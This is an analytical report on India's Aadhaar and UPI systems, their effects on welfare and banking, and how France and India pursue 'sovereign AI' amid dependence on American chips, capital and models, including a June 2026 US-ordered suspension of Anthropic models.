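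Deaths are another source of error. UIDAI had deactivated just over 25 million dead people's numbers by February 2026, according to PIB's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026). But it has issued about 90 million more numbers than there are living holders, so tens of millions of dead people's numbers may still be active. Moneylife's *20mn Aadhaar Numbers of Dead Individuals Deactivated by UIDAI* attributes the problem to the system's design, in which UIDAI has estimated deaths from population projections. A relative could use a number that is still active to keep claiming a dead person's pension.

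The Asian Age's *Rs 300 lakh crore of UPI transactions made in CY2025* gives the monthly UPI figure for December 2025, a record at the time. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reported that the number of payments in November 2026 was 21 per cent higher than a year earlier and that they were worth ₹31.13 trillion. UPI handled about 824 million payments a day that month.

Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number but 9.6 per cent by value, and the average UPI payment was ₹1,297, down from ₹1,848 in 2021. These central bank figures appear in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

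UPI also reaches fewer people than Macron implied when he said that India had brought 1.4 billion people into the digital economy. In October 2026, Sameer Nigam, chief executive of PhonePe, the largest UPI app, put the number of UPI users at 450 million, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). That is about a third of the population. He thought another 600 million could join.

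Macron's speechwriters may have used an old figure for health IDs. India had already issued 797 million by July 2025, according to The Week's *79.71 ABHA accounts created 65.09 crore health records linked* (2025), and 964 million by 12 August 2026, according to PIB (2026).

### Did these systems improve bank access and reduce poverty?

The share of Indian adults with a financial account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 78 per cent in 2021 and 89 per cent in 2024, according to the World Bank's Global Findex surveys. *The design of digital financial infrastructure*, a 2019 Bank for International Settlements paper by D'Silva, Filková, Packer and Tiwari, estimated that India would have needed 47 years to make comparable progress by traditional means.

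The 47-year figure, which Indian officials often quote as the effect of India Stack, is a rough extrapolation. Nobody can observe how India would have developed without Aadhaar, and the government ran its drive to open bank accounts in the same years. Many of the accounts also go unused. In 2021, about a third of Indian account holders had made no deposit or withdrawal in the past year.

The best evidence on poverty comes from an experiment with a forerunner of Aadhaar payments. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) examines biometric smartcards that the state government of Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and wages from a public work scheme. The researchers arranged for the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people, and compared places that got them early with places that got them late. With the cards,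 workers received their wages faster, and the share of money lost before it reached them fell by about two-fifths.

In a later paper on the same experiment, *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), the three economists found that the reform raised the earnings of participating households by 14 per cent and reduced poverty by 26 per cent. Most of the extra income came from private employers, who had to pay more once the public scheme became a real alternative.

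These effects are large, and the random order makes it likely that the reform caused them. But they depended on an already generous programme, because a payment system cannot raise incomes much if the state has little to pay out. Andhra Pradesh also let people without a working card continue to collect their money.

The evidence on UPI is mainly about credit. *Open Banking and Digital Payments* (Alok, Ghosh, Kulkarni and Puri, 2024) compared areas where banks that joined UPI early had a strong presence with areas where they did not. It found that a 10 per cent increase in UPI payments led to about 7 per cent more lending, including to people who had never borrowed before. A lender can look at a vendor's record of digital sales even if the vendor has no credit history. More credit does not necessarily reduce poverty, though, since some people will borrow more than they can repay.

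### What happens when authentication fails?

Fingerprint readers sometimes reject the right person because manual work wears down fingerprints and old people's skin is harder to scan. The check can also fail when a village shop has no internet connection. At a ration shop, a failed check can mean that a family goes without food.

Criticism grew sharply after Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the state of Jharkhand, died in September 2017. Her family said she had starved after officials cancelled their ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The state government blamed malaria.

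Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar then tested biometric checks at Jharkhand's ration shops, in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. The checks were again introduced in a random order. They report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) that the checks alone did not reduce theft, and that people who had not previously linked an ID lost 10 per cent of their benefits. In mid-2017 the state started to use the data to cut the grain it sent to shops. Theft then fell considerably, but so did the amount legitimate beneficiaries received.

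Defenders of Aadhaar reply that such cases are rare and that staff can use an iris scan, a code sent by phone or another document instead. *State of Aadhaar* (2019), a survey of over 147,000 households by the consultancy Dalberg, partly supports them. It found that 0.8 per cent of people had lost access to an important welfare service for reasons related to Aadhaar, and that most users were satisfied.

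Both sides can be right, because 0.8 per cent of India's population is about 11 million people, and they are mostly poor. The difference between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand suggests that the harm depends less on the fingerprint reader than on what officials do when it fails.

### Privacy and the court rulings

Using a single number for banking, tax, welfare and health makes it easier to build a profile of someone's life. In PIB's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), the government says it encrypts personal details and keeps Aadhaar data in India. The law also forbids UIDAI from recording why a person authenticated. But UIDAI has processed more than 170 billion authentications, and even records of when they happened and through which organisation can be revealing.

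The Supreme Court of India settled the main legal questions in two rulings. In August 2017, nine judges held unanimously that the constitution protects privacy. In September 2018, a bench of five upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but limited it:

- The state may require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax.
- Banks and phone companies may not insist on it.
- Private companies may not demand it on the basis of a contract alone.
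- UIDAI may keep authentication records for six months instead of five years.

The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, considered the whole law unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block.

In 2019 Parliament partly restored private companies' access to Aadhaar by letting banks and phone companies use it if the customer volunteers. In January 2025 the government let other private companies apply to use it for services in the public interest. The choice may not mean much for the street vendor in Macron's story, because he can legally offer a bank other documents but has none.

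Security has also been a problem at the system's access points. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune paid ₹500 for a login that showed the names and addresses of Aadhaar holders. UIDAI said that nobody had accessed the biometric data. A biometric breach would have been more serious because people cannot change their fingerprints.

### Who pays for "free" payments?

Macron was right that the vendor pays nothing to accept payments, but banks and payment companies have to run servers, fight fraud and handle complaints.

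In most countries, shops cover these costs through a merchant discount rate (MDR), a small share of each sale. India has had no such charge on UPI since January 2020. The government pays a subsidy instead and budgeted ₹20 billion for the financial year 2026–27, according to Business Standard's *Fintechs flag unpaid UPI incentives as MDR implementation faces delays* (2026). At the rate of UPI use in the first half of 2026, that is less than a tenth of a rupee per payment, and the subsidy also has to cover some debit card payments. In November 2026, industry sources said the government had not paid the subsidy for six quarters.

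In September 2026 India decided to bring the fee back in a limited form. Mondal (2026), in *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000*, describes the terms:

- Shops pay 0.4 per cent on payments above ₹2,000, up to a maximum of ₹300.
- Railways, telecoms, insurance and fuel companies pay a flat ₹5.
- Transfers between individuals remain free, and so do payments up to ₹2,000, which make up more than 95 per cent of payments to merchants.
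- Small vendors who receive up to ₹100,000 a month through UPI codes pay nothing.

For a ₹10,000 refrigerator, the shop would pay ₹40. The customer's bank would get ₹16 of this, the payment gateway ₹12, the UPI app ₹8 and the app's partner bank ₹4, going by the shares in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). The tea seller would still pay nothing, so Macron's description would remain true for him.

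The fee was due to start on 15 October. Opposition parties called it a tax, and traders complained to the finance minister. Two days before the start, NPCI postponed it until after Diwali, and it was still on hold at the end of November. Several states vote in 2027, and even a modest charge for large shops is politically difficult once people are used to a free public service.

### The two dominant apps

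UPI's switch is Indian, but most payments go through apps backed or owned by American companies. Business Standard reported that PhonePe handled 45.1 per cent of payments in October 2026 and Google Pay 31.9 per cent. Walmart backs PhonePe and Alphabet owns Google Pay, according to Entrackr's *PhonePe gains market share in November, Google Pay sees marginal dip*.

NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments. An app above the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but its existing users could keep making payments. NPCI has postponed the deadline twice, most recently to 31 December 2026, and will probably postpone it again. Smaller apps had hoped to use income from the new fee to attract customers.

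Politicians have started to treat this as a sovereignty issue. Opposition politician Randeep Surjewala argued that the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies $50–100 million a year instead of charging shops, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026).

PhonePe's managers reply that their market share does not keep anyone out, because users can switch to another app at any time. There is some truth in this. The two companies' combined share fell from 85.1 to 77 per cent in two years without enforcement of the limit. Open standards have also made dependence on foreign companies less dangerous, because if either company withdrew from India, people could keep their bank accounts and install another app. But the standards have not prevented that dependence. A sudden failure of PhonePe would still interrupt nearly half of all UPI payments, and regulators hesitate to restrict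 a service that so many people use.

### From payments to AI

Several speakers at the 2025 India–France roundtables proposed treating AI itself as digital public infrastructure. Some features of India Stack carry over to AI.

Open standards are the most useful part of India's digital public infrastructure as a model for AI. They let a developer connect an assistant for farmers to existing identity and payment systems and a database of farm subsidies, instead of building these first. They also let the government replace one company's language model with another's without changing the rest of the service.

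The infrastructure's reach also carries over to AI, since hundreds of millions of people already use their phones for payments and public services. Some of its low cost carries over too. *From no bank account to same vendor accepting online payments* (Sonali, 2026) paraphrases Macron as saying that Indian AI tools run on this infrastructure with "near-zero-cost adoption". That is plausible for signing up new users, since they need no new device or account.

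Running an AI model takes far more computing than processing a UPI payment. A payment involves a few short messages and some simple checks, while a small language model with two billion parameters needs roughly four billion calculations for each word or part of a word it produces. Somebody has to pay for the computing capacity each extra question uses, and India already struggles to agree on who should pay for UPI. India subsidises GPUs for its developers, but it buys the chips abroad.

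Quality is also harder to standardise in AI than in payments. A payment of ₹50 works the same way in Tamil as in Hindi, while a language model usually performs worse in a language with less training text. UPI became more useful to everyone as more people joined, because each new user was someone else to pay or be paid by. A model does not improve automatically with more users. Developers have to collect good data, retrain the model and test the result.

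The most important difference is that an AI model's errors can be harder to detect and reverse than a failed payment. Both banks have a record of a failed payment, and the customer gets the money back. If a model gives a farmer the wrong dose of pesticide, the answer may look as convincing as a correct one, and the farmer can't recover a lost crop.

Aadhaar is the better comparison here, because a biometric match is also a statistical judgement that is sometimes wrong. Jharkhand's experience suggests that if an AI system helps decide who receives a benefit, people need another way to obtain it when the system makes a mistake, and officials need to count those mistakes.

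### A test case: Kisan e-Mitra

Macron said India provides AI tools for 200 million farmers in their own dialects. One of the longest-running is Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that the agriculture ministry launched in September 2023. It answers questions about PM-KISAN, a programme that pays landholding farm families ₹6,000 a year in three instalments.

The chatbot depends on India Stack. The government sends the instalments to bank accounts linked to Aadhaar. A farmer whose money has not arrived can ask why, by voice or text, in one of 11 languages. The chatbot looks up the farmer's record and can explain, for instance, that the bank account is not linked or that an identity check is incomplete. Before the chatbot, a farmer might have had to travel to a government office to find out.

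In 2025 the ministry told parliament that the chatbot had answered more than 9.5 million questions and was receiving about 20,000 a day. That is far more than a typical pilot project gets, but it comes to about 7 million questions a year, or one for every 13 of the roughly 97 million farmers who received the August 2025 instalment. Low use is not necessarily a failure, because many farmers have no reason to ask anything if their money arrives on time. Still, it is far below the figure of 200 million farmers with AI tools, which seems to describe how many people could use such services.

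The ministry's figures also count answers without showing how many were correct or solved the farmer's problem. An independent check would be fairly easy because the correct answers are in the government's payment database. An evaluator could compare them with the chatbot's answers to a sample of questions in each language.

Farming advice is more difficult to provide. In its February 2026 budget, the government proposed Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool that would combine official farm databases with guidance from agricultural researchers. The right answer to a question about pests depends on the crop, the soil, the weather and how well the farmer describes the problem, so it can't simply be looked up in a database.

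Simpler channels can reach more people. In the summer of 2025, the ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start. Farmers didn't need a smartphone or have to ask a question, and anyone could check the forecast against the date the rains arrived.

### UPI in France

France was the first European country to accept UPI, but so far the service there is mainly for Indian tourists. It started in early 2024 with tickets for the Eiffel Tower, where Indians are the second-largest group of foreign visitors, according to NPCI's *UPI is Now Accepted in France*. A visitor scans a code on the ticket website and pays from an Indian bank account. The French payment company Lyra handles the merchant's side.

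The department store Galeries Lafayette then began accepting UPI at its main Paris shop in July 2024, shortly before the Olympic Games, according to NPCI International's *UPI goes live at Galeries Lafayette's flagship store in Paris* (2024). The next expansion came nearly two years later, around Modi's visit in June 2026. Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, announced the launch at the company's store in Nice, according to The Free Press Journal's *India launches UPI at Galeries Lafayette in France*.

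India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that the airports of Paris and Nice would be next to accept UPI (Gothi, *UPI Expansion In France*, 2026). Modi told Indians living in France on 18 June that the use of UPI there would expand (ANI, *UPI Expansion in France*, 2026). Three weeks later, Ghosh wrote in a blog post that the airports had begun to accept it (*UPI Goes Live At Eiffel Tower, French Airports*, 2026), but neither NPCI nor the airports seem to have confirmed this.

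A separate project, which could matter more to people living in Europe, would link UPI to TIPS, the euro area's instant payment system. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the European Central Bank (ECB) have agreed to start building the link, according to the RBI's *Interlinking of Unified Payments Interface (UPI) with the TARGET Instant Payment Settlement*. Once the link is running, an Indian engineer in Lyon could send money home from a French bank account more quickly and perhaps more cheaply. The ECB also expects such links to support the international role of the euro.

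Neither project would replace France's own payment systems. For everyday payments, large French banks support Wero, a European service launched in 2024 to reduce dependence on American card companies and apps.

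## How do France and India pursue "sovereign AI", and on whom do they still depend?

A few companies, most of them American, design the chips, run the largest data centres and train the best AI models. This makes AI harder for a country to build by itself than a payment system, which it can build largely alone if it has its own banks and ordinary servers. France and India have each built models and computing capacity of their own, but both still run their models on American chips, and neither has a model as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

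### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Governments and companies use the term in at least four senses:

- ownership: domestic companies or the state own the model and the machines that run it
- control: nobody abroad can switch the system off, change it or read its data
- local data and languages: the model works well in the country's languages, and its people's data stays under the country's law
- freedom to switch: users can replace one supplier with another at a bearable cost.

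A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a French hospital uses an American model in a data centre near Paris. The patients' data stays in France, but the American company can withdraw the model. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also require the company to hand over data it stores abroad. The hospital could instead download an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the numbers the model learned in training. Nobody can take that copy back, so the hospital controls the model even if its owner is Chinese.

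Most people in the debate emphasize the meaning of sovereignty that suits them. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* defines it as control over which models a customer uses, where they run and how much compute is available to them, all of which Mistral sells. PSL University's *AI India Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes the Paris university's president, El Mouhoub Mouhoud, who wants strategic autonomy to rest on secure data sharing. According to Open Magazine, Macron said at AIIMS on 18 February that AI depended mainly on computing capacity, talent and capital. He left out chips, which neither country can make at the level AI needs.

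### India's path: cheap GPUs and models in many languages

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years. A little under half is for compute, and the rest is for models, datasets, applications, training and start-ups.

The government does not buy the GPUs itself. The scheme works like this:

1. Private data-centre companies, such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Tata Communications, bid to supply GPU time.
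2. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price, and other companies can join if they match it.
3. A start-up, researcher or public body applies for GPU time through a government portal and explains what it wants to build.
4. If officials approve the project, the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill and the user pays the rest.

Users pay about ₹65 per GPU-hour on average, or roughly 70 US cents, though the newest chips cost more. Indian ministers compare this with $2.50 to $3 abroad. Start-ups have to apply for the GPUs and wait for approval, although Macron said India offered them "to every startup".

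The discount matters most to companies that train large models. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. This costs about $13 million at ₹65 an hour but would cost $45 million at $2.50, more than Sarvam had raised in its first large funding round.

The scheme is less suited to training at the largest scale. India's 38,000 GPUs are spread across many data centres belonging to different companies, so no developer can use them all at once. The biggest American clusters hold hundreds of thousands of chips in one place. In February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000 more GPUs, but it gave the Mission ₹10 billion for the financial year 2026–27, half of what it had originally budgeted the year before.

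#### The government-backed models

The Mission supports twelve organisations that are building models. Two of them presented models at the New Delhi summit. Sarvam launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and published the weights of both in March 2026. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, launched Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages.

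Macron's description of India's strategy as building small models for smartphones was therefore out of date. Sarvam's model, with 105 billion parameters, needs a server with several GPUs, although it is fairly cheap to run because it uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each word or part of a word. Many Indian developers still build small models, but the government now funds large ones too.

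Sarvam's own test results are respectable for a company of its size. Its larger model scored about 79 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, and 45 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Sarvam also used another AI system to compare answers in Indian languages, and it rated Sarvam's model above its rivals about nine times out of ten. That would be the most useful result for India, but companies choose the rivals and questions in such comparisons, and AI judges have biases. Independent tests with native speakers would be better evidence.

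### France's path: Mistral, nuclear power and foreign investors

France relies mainly on one company, Mistral, for its AI models. Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023. It publishes the weights of many of its models and sells others to businesses and governments, often for use on the customer's own machines.

Mistral has since become a compute company as well. It is building a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to fill it with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. It is also investing in a data centre in Sweden. In August 2026 it announced plans for up to one gigawatt (GW) of capacity in Europe by 2030. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations have agreed to buy part of this unbuilt capacity for several years. They are the Dutch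 chip-equipment maker ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, and three French institutions: the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and the public investor Caisse des Dépôts. Their contracts should make it easier for Mistral to borrow, but they will have to find compute elsewhere if construction runs late.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in a deal that valued it at more than €21 billion. The company calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026).

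Mistral's most revealing customer is Microsoft, which in July made a "multibillion-dollar" commitment to expand its AI capacity in Europe with Mistral. Under the same agreement, Microsoft offers Mistral's models in its own products, including versions that run with no outside connection, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) argues that the deal matters more than Mistral's valuation because a French company now rents GPUs to an American giant.

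The deal strengthens Mistral but makes a French champion of sovereign AI partly dependent on an American customer. Any GPUs that Microsoft uses are unavailable to others. If Microsoft left, Mistral would still have to repay its loans.

#### Electricity as an advantage

France generates about two-thirds of its electricity in nuclear power stations and usually has some to spare. Macron said it had exported 90 terawatt-hours (TWh) the year before. The planned data centres would use a good part of this surplus, as one GW of capacity running at full power all year consumes almost 9 TWh.

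The Japanese investor SoftBank has committed to develop 5 GW of data centre capacity in France, which could use up to 44 TWh a year, about half of France's electricity exports. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the investment at up to €75 billion, including about €45 billion for a first phase of 3.1 GW in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. SoftBank announced the plan around Choose France, the government's annual investment summit, where companies promised €93 billion across 71 projects. If that total includes the full plan, SoftBank accounts for about four-fifths of it.

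SoftBank's plan works out at €15 billion per GW. Common industry estimates for a data centre full of the latest GPUs are two or three times higher, so SoftBank's figure probably leaves out many of the chips. These would have to be bought separately, most likely from Nvidia.

### Did Macron get his numbers right?

On 9 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, Macron announced on French television €109 billion of private investment. The Digital Watch transcript of his New Delhi speech gives the amount as "$109 billion". Macron may have misspoken, or the transcription software may have supplied the wrong currency. The pledge was worth about $129 billion at the February 2026 exchange rate, so the transcript's figure is about $20 billion too low.

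| Macron's figure in New Delhi | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 38,000 GPUs in India | Right. The official count was about 38,200, including some Google chips of a different type. |
| India built "the first government-funded AI" | Wrong, if the transcript is accurate. A French public supercomputer trained the open model BLOOM in 2022, and an Emirati state institute released Falcon in 2023. |
| $109 billion of AI investment in France | Right number, wrong currency |
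| 58 billion of this in 2025 | Doubtful as a figure for money spent |
| €200 billion committed in Europe | Overstated. This is the amount that the EU hopes to mobilise, most of it from private companies. |
| Mistral worth €12 billion | Right at the time. Its value had risen above €21 billion by September 2026. |
| 90 TWh of electricity exports | Right. Net exports were about 92 TWh in 2025, a French record. |
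| 500,000 engineers, the world's second-largest developer community | Two different statistics. India does rank second on the software platform GitHub, but with more than 20 million developers. |

Macron's figure of 58 billion for 2025 is the hardest to interpret because he gave no currency and did not say whether companies had spent the money, signed contracts or chosen sites. Spending €58 billion in one year would equal nearly 2 per cent of France's economic output, which is implausible for data centres that take years to build. He more likely meant projects that had moved beyond a first announcement.

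Foreign investors promised much of the €109 billion, which was never a French government budget. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield €20 billion, together between 46 and 64 per cent of the total.

### Who supplies each layer?

An AI service depends on several layers of inputs, and the two countries' dependence varies a great deal from one to the next.

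| Layer | Who supplies France | Who supplies India |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD of the United States design them. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. | The same companies, plus Intel and Google |
| Cloud | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OVHcloud, Scaleway and Mistral are domestic alternatives. | Mainly the same three. Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio are domestic alternatives. |
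| Models | Mistral, alongside American and Chinese models | Sarvam and BharatGen, alongside American and Chinese models |
| Data | French archives and public data, plus web text that is mostly in English | Government collections of speech and text in Indian languages, plus the same web text |
| Capital | SoftBank, Brookfield and the Emirates for data centres. ASML, American funds and French investors for Mistral. | Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the Indian groups Reliance and Adani, and the Emirates |
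| Energy | French nuclear power stations, running on imported uranium | Mostly Indian coal, with a growing share of solar power that uses many Chinese parts |
| Talent | French universities. American laboratories in Paris also train and hire researchers. | A very large domestic workforce, though many leading researchers move to the United States |

#### American chips

France and India have less choice over chips than over any other layer of AI. Even their most "sovereign" machines use American-designed chips. The French company Eviden is building Alice Recoque, the publicly funded supercomputer that Macron mentioned in New Delhi, but it will run mainly on AMD chips. India is building its first large chip factories, but they will make simpler chips for cars, appliances and telecoms equipment.

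The American government has shown that it can treat France and India differently. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that let France buy AI chips freely but capped sales to India at roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years, with some exceptions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. India still had a clear warning that the United States could limit its supply, and the two countries' February 2026 trade framework provides for more trade in GPUs.

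Europe has some leverage. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and it is Mistral's largest shareholder. But ASML is Dutch, its machines contain American parts, and a European ban on exporting them would hurt Europe's own chip supply.

#### American money in India

In late 2025, three American companies announced investments in India far larger than the IndiaAI Mission:

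- Google promised $15 billion over five years, mainly for an AI data-centre hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam.
- Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years for cloud and AI capacity, skills and operations.
- Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, including online retail.

Microsoft's pledge alone is about 14 times the Mission's five-year budget. Companies that sell AI models followed in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to take 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity from the Tata group, with an option to grow to 1 gigawatt, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week.

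These investments bring India jobs, tax revenue and faster services, and Indian courts can more easily reach data stored in the country. The American owners can still decide which models run in their data centres and on what terms. Indian groups are investing on a similar scale. Reliance and Adani each promised about $100 billion for AI and data centres at the New Delhi summit, spread over seven to ten years. If they keep these promises, India will own much more of its infrastructure, but it still won't own the chip designs.

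#### Emirati money in both countries

Macron used the United Arab Emirates as his example of partnership without dependency. France and the Emirates signed an agreement on 6 February 2025 for an AI campus of about 1 GW. The partners in the campus, at Fouju, south-east of Paris, are the Emirati fund MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, the French company Mistral, and Nvidia. They have since raised the planned capacity to 1.4 GW and hope to open the campus in 2028. Because Bpifrance and Mistral are partners, France has more say over the campus than it would over a purely foreign data centre.

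The Emirates agreed with India on a supercomputing cluster, investment in data centres and a study of "digital embassies", meaning data stores in one country that stay under the other's law. Macron said the announcement came the week before his speech, but the main commitments date from a visit by the Emirati president on 19 January 2026. During the New Delhi summit, the Emirati company G42 said it would install the supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chip designer.

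Both projects therefore combine Emirati money with American chips. The Emirates need American export licences for their own advanced chips and have tied their AI plans closely to Washington, so if the United States limited supplies to France or India, Emirati partners would have strong reasons to go along. Emirati money makes France and India less dependent on American investors but gives them little protection from American export controls.

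### The events behind Macron's June 2026 warning

On 14 June 2026, Macron and Modi opened Bharat Innovates, a conference in Nice for Indian start-ups. Macron said recent days had shown a "temptation to close up the AI models and to make them a power tool", as quoted in the Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026). He added that India and France believed in cooperation and open models. He did not name any country or company.

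He was almost certainly thinking of an American order issued two days earlier. On Friday 12 June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. It had released Fable widely only that week, and had restricted access to the more advanced Mythos because of its hacking abilities. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company disagreed with the order and said the government had not specified its security concerns.

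Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic added new safeguards and restored both models on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days.

European politicians had worried for years about an American "kill switch" for technology. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had now effectively used one for the first time. The timing made it worse, because G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, with Macron as host and Modi as a guest. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that America's allies arrived unsettled.

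In Evian, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but he criticised their response as "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* also reports his view that democracies should keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments. In front of Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies, he warned that the power to "turn off the switch" overnight could damage American companies as well as their customers. Modi voiced the same fear of losing access, according to PoweredByAI's *World leaders want American AI* (2026).

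Macron's two demands are hard to reconcile. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, authoritarian governments can download them as easily as anyone else. To keep the most dangerous models from such governments, democracies have to close those models to some extent. Macron's real objection seems to have been that the United States had put France among the countries denied access.

In the short term, Macron looked for a way to regain access to Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. Such a scheme would reduce the risk of another sudden cut-off, but the United States would still decide who qualified.

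The episode also shows which kinds of sovereignty protect a country from a cut-off. Storing data locally would not have helped, because the order applied to users based on their nationality, wherever the model ran. A business that could switch quickly to another model would have lost some quality and a few days' work. Customers running Mistral's or Sarvam's weights on their own machines would not have been affected. A ban on new chips would take effect more slowly, because GPUs already in a data centre would keep running, though their owners would struggle to repair and replace them.

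### How far behind are French and Indian models?

No French or Indian model is among the best in late 2026. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

The SWE-bench test of software repairs offers a rough way to measure the gap in time:

- Mistral's Devstral 2 scored 72 per cent in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had reached the same level in May 2025, about seven months earlier.
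- Sarvam's largest model scored 45 per cent in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed that level in October 2024, about 17 months earlier.

This comparison rests on a single test, which the companies ran on their own models with somewhat different tools. Devstral specializes in programming, so the result probably overstates Mistral's overall performance, since its general models trailed by more. Sarvam did better on mathematics and science than on software, where its gap was closer to a year.

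The leading companies have continued to advance since then. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that Mistral trails them by six months to a year, and Indian developers by more than a year. A model that is a year behind can still translate a form or summarise a medical letter, but it will do much worse at long programming projects or scientific research.

Mistral's catalogue points to the same gap. ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mistral included Chinese language models in its offer of European sovereignty. Customers can run these models on European machines under European law, so they have control and can switch. But Mistral would have less reason to offer them if its own models were better at everything.

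### Can middle powers avoid depending on the United States and China?

Macron argues for the partnership in terms of "middle powers", countries with considerable wealth or talent but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. In Mumbai on 17 February he said neither France nor India wanted to be subject to "any form of hegemony", DW (2026) reported. The next day he called the global AI race "unsustainable" and said the Franco-Indian approach made more sense, according to Reuters' *Macron talks sustainable AI and partnership with India* (2026).

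The argument needs four premises:

1. Depending on American or Chinese AI is dangerous, because either government can cut off access for its own reasons.
2. Most people and businesses can manage with models somewhat below the best.
3. Middle powers have enough engineers, money, electricity and customers between them to keep producing such models.
4. They will be more reliable partners for each other than the two large powers are.

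The 19-day cut-off in June made the danger of dependence much easier to believe. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, used it to present the G7 with a choice between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom". He told the leaders in Evian that democracies should make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the best (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*). He is persuasive, but Cohere sells the kind of AI he wants governments to buy. One cut-off also does not prove that another will follow. American companies lose money and trust each time, and they will lobby against further cut-offs.

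The argument that somewhat weaker models are good enough is hardest to defend in cybersecurity. Anthropic developed Mythos to find flaws in software so that defenders can repair them. If attackers have a better model than the people who protect a French bank or an Indian power grid, the defenders may lose, even if their own model is sovereign. Supporters of the middle-power approach can reply that this is a reason to seek access to American models as well, as Macron did in Evian. That is sensible, but it gives up independence in the area where security matters most.

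Middle powers that pool their money still have to buy chips from Nvidia. They could build up stocks, buy from several American designers and support European and Indian ones, but replacing the leading chips would take many years. Another approach is to use less compute, in line with Macron's remark that the smartest AI is not the most expensive. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 supports his view. However, the largest companies can use the same methods and have more chips to use them on.

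France and India have been reliable partners in defence, but their interests in AI differ. On 20 February 2026, the day after Macron's speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. India evidently saw no contradiction between the two partnerships. Because it wants many partners, it will not choose French technology over a better or cheaper American offer.

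Atlantico's *Ne pas fracturer l'IA planétaire* (2026) argues that Europe has lost the race in large consumer models and should concentrate on AI for industry, on "world models" that learn how physical environments behave, and on setting standards. This would build on the strengths of French and German manufacturers. But industrial systems increasingly include general language models, so Europe would still need a supplier for those.

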